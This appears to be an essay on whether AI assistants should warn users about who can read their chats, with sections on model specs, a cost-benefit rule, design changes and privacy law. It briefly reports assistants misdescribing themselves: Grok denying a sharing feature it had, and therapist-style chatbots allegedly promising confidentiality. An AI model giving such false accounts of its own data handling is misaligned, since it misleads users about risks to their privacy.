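An app can hold a message back before it leaves the device, as the students' panel did, but an assistant can comment on the name of the warehouse only after the provider has received it. One student asked the chatbot to replace everyone's name in a set of emails to protect their identities. The edited emails might have been safer to forward, but he had already sent the real names to the provider.

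The assistant can do better by speaking before the user discloses anything. Another student announced that he was about to share some emails and wanted their tone classified. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could have asked for only the body of each email, without the sender's details. A detector would have had nothing to flag, because the student hadn't pasted anything yet. A request like this also shows the user what the task needs, and it's less likely to scare them off than a notice about risk.

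Users can ask an assistant questions as well. Four of the ten students couldn't tell from the labels how the panel's options differed, and an assistant could have explained the difference between a fake value and a vaguer one. It could also explain who can read the chat, but only if the provider has given it that information.

Tone may matter more in conversation. A person who has just described being hit and gets a remark about privacy in reply may feel that the assistant has changed the subject. A warning in a side panel is easier to ignore, so it is less hurtful but also less effective.

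The assistant normally can't warn users when they press the share button, because the app can create a link without running the model. To warn the woman with the tremor, the assistant would have to bring up the subject earlier, perhaps when she writes that she wants to show the answer to her husband.

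## Whether warning is the assistant's job

An assistant can learn that the woman needs a warning only from what she writes. If she writes, "I haven't told anyone else about the tremor, so I'm glad this stays here," she has stated a mistaken belief about who will read the chat.

An assistant *models a user's privacy expectation* when it estimates who she thinks can read the conversation, compares that with who actually can, and acts on the difference. "Expectation" here means a prediction, so if she already knows that the provider's contractors may read her chat but objects, the assistant has no mistake to correct.

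Most users never state what they believe about privacy, so for them an assistant would have to start from what people usually believe. Surveys such as Malki and colleagues' are a rough guide. The assistant can then adjust its estimate using remarks in the chat. Someone who writes "my husband will want to see this" probably has one reader in mind, while someone who complains that the company keeps everything doesn't need to be told that chats are stored.

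Users can also be too suspicious. The woman might leave out the forklift because she wrongly thinks her employer can open her personal account, and correcting her would get her better medical advice. But reassurance is riskier than warning, because she may disclose more if an assistant wrongly tells her that nobody else can read the chat, while a mistaken warning would cause her some inconvenience.

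An assistant can sometimes act on the difference between what users expect and what happens to their conversations without mentioning it. Because chat titles often reach advertising companies, a provider could have the model title a chat "Hand question" instead of "Tremor from forklift work". This wouldn't interrupt the user, though she might have more trouble finding the chat again.

### What the model can and cannot see

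| Fact | How the model could get it | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| What she has disclosed in this chat | From the text | The provider |
| What she disclosed in earlier chats | From memory, if the provider adds it | The provider |
| Whether training is switched on | Only if the provider adds it | The provider |
| Whether an employer or parent has access | Only if she mentions it or the provider adds it | The provider, for linked accounts |
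| Whether she will press Share later | Only if she mentions it | The app, once she presses it |
| Whether someone else uses her phone | Only if she mentions it | Perhaps nobody but her |

The model may not even have the full text. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) explained that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations before the model processes them, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. It added that users may not realise this. If the woman asks at the end of a month-long chat whether the chat is safe to send to her husband, the model may be checking a version without her first messages.

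Other companies also build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI wrote that the model can't determine whether such a product has a separate end user or what that person sees. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a November 2026 announcement of special configurations for health care. The announcement refers developers to requirements for handling protected health information. The question about the tremor could therefore reach the same model through a clinic's app or a free ChatGPT account, under quite different rules.

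A model's knowledge of its provider can also go out of date. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats indefinitely. Ars Technica reported that this worried users who had thought their deleted and temporary chats were gone. A model trained on the company's older help pages would probably have kept telling people that deletion takes 30 days.

Providers could fix much of this by adding a few facts to the context window at the start of each chat, such as the type of account, the training setting and what a share link does. They would have to take those facts from the live settings, because text copied once from a help page would go out of date too.

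An assistant without such facts may still answer confidently. Grok's account on X denied that Grok had a sharing feature like ChatGPT's. The model writes most of that account's replies, so the false denial probably came from Grok itself.

False promises of confidentiality are a more serious mistake. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. His office alleged that chatbots presented as mental health tools told users their conversations were confidential, while the companies' terms let them log the conversations and use them for advertising. The allegation was unproven when the investigation opened, but it is plausible, because a model playing a therapist is likely to write what therapists tell their patients, including that sessions are confidential.

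No one seems to have systematically tested whether assistants describe their own data handling correctly, although such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could open accounts with different settings and ask each assistant whether the provider will train on the chat, who can open a share link, and when a deleted chat disappears. They would then compare the answers with the settings and the provider's current documents. An assistant that said it couldn't see the settings and told the user where to find them should pass.

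### What developers ask of their models

The privacy rule in OpenAI's 2025 Spec was about other people's information. The model should give out a mayor's office number, for example, but not her personal one. If a user uploaded an alumni directory and asked for a list of names and phone numbers, OpenAI wanted the model to make the list and assume the user had the right to supply the file.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, with more attention to what users disclose about themselves. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the company now asks for "contextual integrity" by name. In one example, a woman has told ChatGPT in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant. She later asks for a message to her colleagues about changing the restaurant, a detail given in Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*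 (2026). The draft must not reveal the pregnancy, even though she never told the model to leave it out. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

Under the new rules, KIberblick reports, the model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has, and it should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used earlier context. Before it uses a remembered fact, it should weigh the benefit against risks such as revealing the fact to the wrong audience. If unclear or sensitive matters arise, it should state its assumption or ask. OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

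All these rules apply to what the model does with a disclosure and how it describes its own memory. KIberblick mentions no instruction to tell users who else can read a chat. The pregnancy rule would keep the woman's tremor out of an unrelated email to her manager, but it wouldn't help her when she presses Share.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give the model little guidance in difficult cases. The pregnancy example looks like one of these, because the colleagues can move the booking without knowing the reason. The example would be harder if the pregnant woman wanted to avoid a sushi restaurant and a colleague asked why.

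The 2025 Spec's closest guidance on unprompted warnings is about physical danger. If a live video shows the user working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the model should warn them. If the user walks away from a pan on a lit stove, the model should stay silent until there is dark smoke, and OpenAI classed warning before then as a violation. Commenting on privacy after every health question would be much like warning about the pan too early.

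Anthropic says it trains its models specifically to respect privacy, using a written set of principles it calls a "constitution". Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should volunteer relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh this, such as the legitimate business reasons of a company that deploys it. This default would cover telling a user who can open a link, at least if the company had no good reason to object. The constitution also bars Claude from helping such a company act illegally against its users, for instance by collecting their data without authorisation.

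Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). "Human control" here means people's control over AI systems, not a user's control over who reads her words. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

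Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, so they don't show how often a model gets privacy wrong. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

### When a warning is worth the interruption

One way to decide is to compare the harm that a warning can be expected to prevent with the cost of giving it:

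warn if *p* × *h* × *q* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that someone the user doesn't expect will read the chat, *h* is the harm if that happens, *q* is the chance that a warning prevents it, and *c* is the downside of interrupting.

The user's expectation affects *p*, the chance that an outsider reads the chat multiplied by the chance that she hasn't allowed for that outsider. If there is a 4% chance that someone besides her husband will read the shared chat, and a 50% chance that she thinks only he can, *p* is 2%. For a user who already knows the link is public, *p* is close to zero and a warning is only a nuisance.

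The table uses invented numbers. One unit is the annoyance of dismissing a notice, and the harm of an unexpected reader learning about the tremor is 2,000 units. Interrupting a health question does 6 units of harm, 1 from the annoyance and 5 from a 1% chance that she gives up and loses advice worth 500 units. Interrupting her when she shares the chat does only 1 unit of harm, because she already has the advice.

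| | Private health question | Same question in a work account | Same chat, about to be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unexpected reader (*p*) | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Harm (*h*) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a warning prevents it (*q*) | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected benefit (*p* × *h* × *q*) | 0.2 | 8 | 20 |
| Cost of interrupting (*c*) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Warn? | No | Yes, narrowly | Yes |

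A warning is unlikely to help with the private question because the provider already has her message. For the warning to break even, the chance of an unexpected reader would have to be 3%, which is 30 times the estimate. In the sharing case, the warning would still be worth giving even if any one of the three estimates behind its benefit were ten times too high.

The warning is only narrowly justified for the work account. If the chance that an administrator reads the chat were 0.7%, the benefit would fall to 5.6 and the warning would no longer be worthwhile.

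Each warning also makes the next less effective. If users had learned to click past the sharing warning, so that it helped only 2% of the time, its benefit would be 0.8, less than the burden of showing it. A provider that applies the rule to each warning separately will therefore show too many.

The harm varies far more between people than the table shows. For someone whose violent partner may pick up her phone, the harm might be a hundred times greater, and a warning about the private question would then have a benefit of 20. But the partner could also read the warning, since it would become part of the chat, so the assistant would need to think as carefully about how to word it as about whether to give it.

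The rule should also count harm to people the user mentions, such as a colleague with the same tremor. He may not know the chat exists, and so have no expectations about its privacy, but a stranger who reads about him can still hurt him.

### The argument for a duty to warn

Even if a warning is worth giving, it may not be the assistant's job to give it. An assistant can't owe anyone anything in the way a person can, so "the assistant should warn her" means that the provider should build an assistant that warns her. The argument for this depends on four claims, in italics here, and each is open to objection.

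*Some users disclose or share things only because they are wrong about who can read them.* This is the easiest of the four to accept, given what the surveys found and what Grok users told Martin. Other users know who can read a chat and don't mind. A short statement of fact hardly inconveniences them, provided they don't see it every day.

*An assistant can sometimes notice a user's mistake about privacy when nothing else in the product would.* A share window shows everyone the same words, but an assistant can respond to a user who writes that she is glad the chat "stays here".

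The objection is that noticing a user's misunderstanding about privacy requires profiling her. The software has to infer what she believes, how sensitive her problem is, and perhaps whom she is afraid of. If the provider stored those inferences, it would have a list of the users who least understand where their messages go, which an advertiser or an abusive spouse's lawyer might want. But the model has to read the message anyway, so if the provider discards the inferences after the reply, they add little to what it already has.

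That answer is sound but incomplete, because a provider can't improve its warnings without recording who received them and what happened next. It could collect this information from volunteers, or keep only total counts. It shouldn't let the assistant's memory hold an entry such as "believes that her chats are confidential".

*Warning the user leaves the choice with her.* An adult who describes her symptoms to an assistant hasn't asked what it thinks of her judgement, so a warning might seem paternalistic. John Stuart Mill answered a similar objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is only a possibility, others should warn him and let him decide.

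OpenAI takes nearly the same position in its current Spec. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the company allows the model to point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should tell people they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

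The assistant could tell the user once that anyone with the link can read the chat, and then help her share it. If it refused to prepare the chat until she removed the warehouse's name, it would be deciding for her. A warning that frightens her out of asking about the tremor also affects her choice, even though it forbids nothing, so only some warnings leave the choice to her.

*Anyone who can easily prevent a serious harm, and who helped create the mistake behind it, ought to prevent it.* Most people would accept this principle, and providers did help create the mistake by designing a screen that shows only two parties and an assistant that is easy to confide in. But there are three reasons to doubt that the principle requires the assistant to warn users.

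The provider has a conflict of interest. Candid chats are useful for training and, at some companies, for choosing ads, and the provider also chooses the numbers that go into any decision rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* refers to the company's commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. Outsiders can't see the training, but they could look for bias in the assistant's responses. Warning users about a public link has almost no downside for the provider, while reminding them that they can opt out of training leaves it with less data. If an assistant readily gave the warning but hardly ever the reminder, that would be evidence that the conflict affects what it tells users.

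Warnings can also be used against users in court. In the Heppner case, the judge relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy. If Claude had told Heppner that others might see the chat, the transcript would have been much stronger evidence against him. A provider can reduce this risk by stating the facts ("Anyone with this link can read the chat") without asking the user to agree to them ("By continuing, you accept that others may read this"). But however a warning is worded, a court could use it as proof that the user knew.

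Recent events best support the objection that warnings move responsibility from the people who design a product to the people who use it. Schneier (2026), in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, quotes Anthropic's statement that people who share a conversation "are making that content publicly accessible", and describes the company's position as "not their problem". In 2025, Google had likewise pointed to website owners, and OpenAI to the box its users ticked. Each company was describing a decision that someone else had made. If an assistant warned its users, the provider could point to that warning too.

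This objection is right that a provider shouldn't warn users about a danger it could remove without taking much away from them. Once OpenAI had withdrawn its search checkbox, it no longer needed a clearer caption. But users will still make some mistakes however well the provider designs its product, and the objection doesn't show that silence is better for those.

These objections leave the assistant with a fairly narrow duty. It should correct a user who states a false belief about who can read the chat, and answer truthfully if she asks. If she writes that she is about to share something, it should also tell her what sharing does, provided it has accurate information.

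The duty to warn is stronger when the assistant does the sharing. Assistants now carry out tasks in other apps, so the woman might tell hers to make a link and send it to her husband, in which case the assistant knows about the link because it makes it. KIberblick gives an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. An agent that regularly sends things to her husband should likewise ask before using a link that anyone can open.

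### Changing the design instead

| Change | What it prevents | What it leaves | What users give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private defaults, such as invitations by name | Strangers opening a forwarded link | Screenshots, shared accounts | Quick sharing with people who have no account |
| Links that expire | Strangers opening the chat months later | Copies made before the link expires | Permanent links |
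| Pages kept out of search | Strangers finding the chat by searching | Forwarding, web archives | Being found, for the few who want it |
| A check before sharing | Publication of details the user agrees to cut | Details the check misses | Some time |
| Processing the provider can't read | Human review and training | Share links, other people using the device | Features that need the provider to see the text |

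Private defaults protect people who never read a warning, which is probably most people. They can also make the warning unnecessary. If invitations by name reduced the chance of an unexpected reader from 2% to 0.02%, the warning in the invented example would have a benefit of 0.2, less than the harm done by interrupting. Users can still choose a public link, and a warning shown then would reach fewer people, all of whom had just chosen the riskier option.

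Expiring links suit the way people usually share. The woman's husband will probably read the chat the same evening, so a link that closes after a week would be enough for her. It might still turn up in search results a year later, but it would no longer work. People who need links that last, for example to cite a chat in an article, could extend the period. Keeping pages out of search would be an even smaller burden, so it is hard to justify not doing it.

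A check before sharing deals with what the page contains. People in Li, Xiao and Li's experiment left most identifying details in even with a model's help, so a check works better alongside a restricted link than in place of one. The provider could use the model for this check, which would make it partly the app's job and partly the assistant's, because the app would start the check when the user presses the share button and the model would read the page.

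The last change in the table goes furthest. Messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, but a model needs readable text to write a reply. Someone with a good enough computer can avoid the problem by running a small model at home. In 2024 Apple introduced another method, Private Cloud Compute. Before sending a request, the phone checks a cryptographic proof that the server is running software Apple has published for inspection. The phone then encrypts the request so that only approved servers can open it. The server deletes the data after answering, and Apple designed the system so that its own staff can't see the data.

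A provider that can't read chats can't train on them, have contractors review them or hand over their text. It also can't alert a parent to a threat of suicide, and it will have more trouble spotting people who use the assistant to plan crimes. Even with private processing, the provider would have to remove advertising code from its website to keep chats private, because that code runs in the user's browser, where the text is readable.

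None of these changes would help a user who wrongly thinks that her work account is private or that her partner can't open the app. An assistant might notice the mistake from what she writes.

### What the law asks of the provider

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation places its main duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer assistant, that is normally the provider. When the controller collects people's data, Article 13 requires it to tell them who will receive the data and how long it will keep the data, or how it decides this. Article 12 requires the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easy to find. A provider could meet these duties through a notice, the app or the assistant's replies.

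Article 25 regulates the design itself. By default, a controller must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. How this applies to Grok's share button in 2025 depends on what counts as intervention. xAI could argue that each user intervened by pressing Share. A user could answer that she pressed it to send a chat to one colleague, and that xAI's default opened the chat to search engines. Her reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, since otherwise pressing any button could count as permission for whatever the provider had attached to it.

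The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had promised to keep clients' health data private and then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. People wrote BetterHelp's promises, but if an assistant tells a user that her chat is confidential, the FTC could plausibly treat that statement as the provider's own claim, regardless of the provider's written policy.

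In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The inquiry may have little to do with share links, but if the companies have tested how users understand the wording in their sharing windows, the FTC has the power to ask for the results.

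The FTC's test for unfairness also gives providers a reason to favour warnings. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A clear warning makes the injury easier to avoid, so adding one improves a provider's legal position even if every shared chat stays as open as before. A warning doesn't help a provider comply with Article 25, which requires the default to be closed whatever the provider has told the user.
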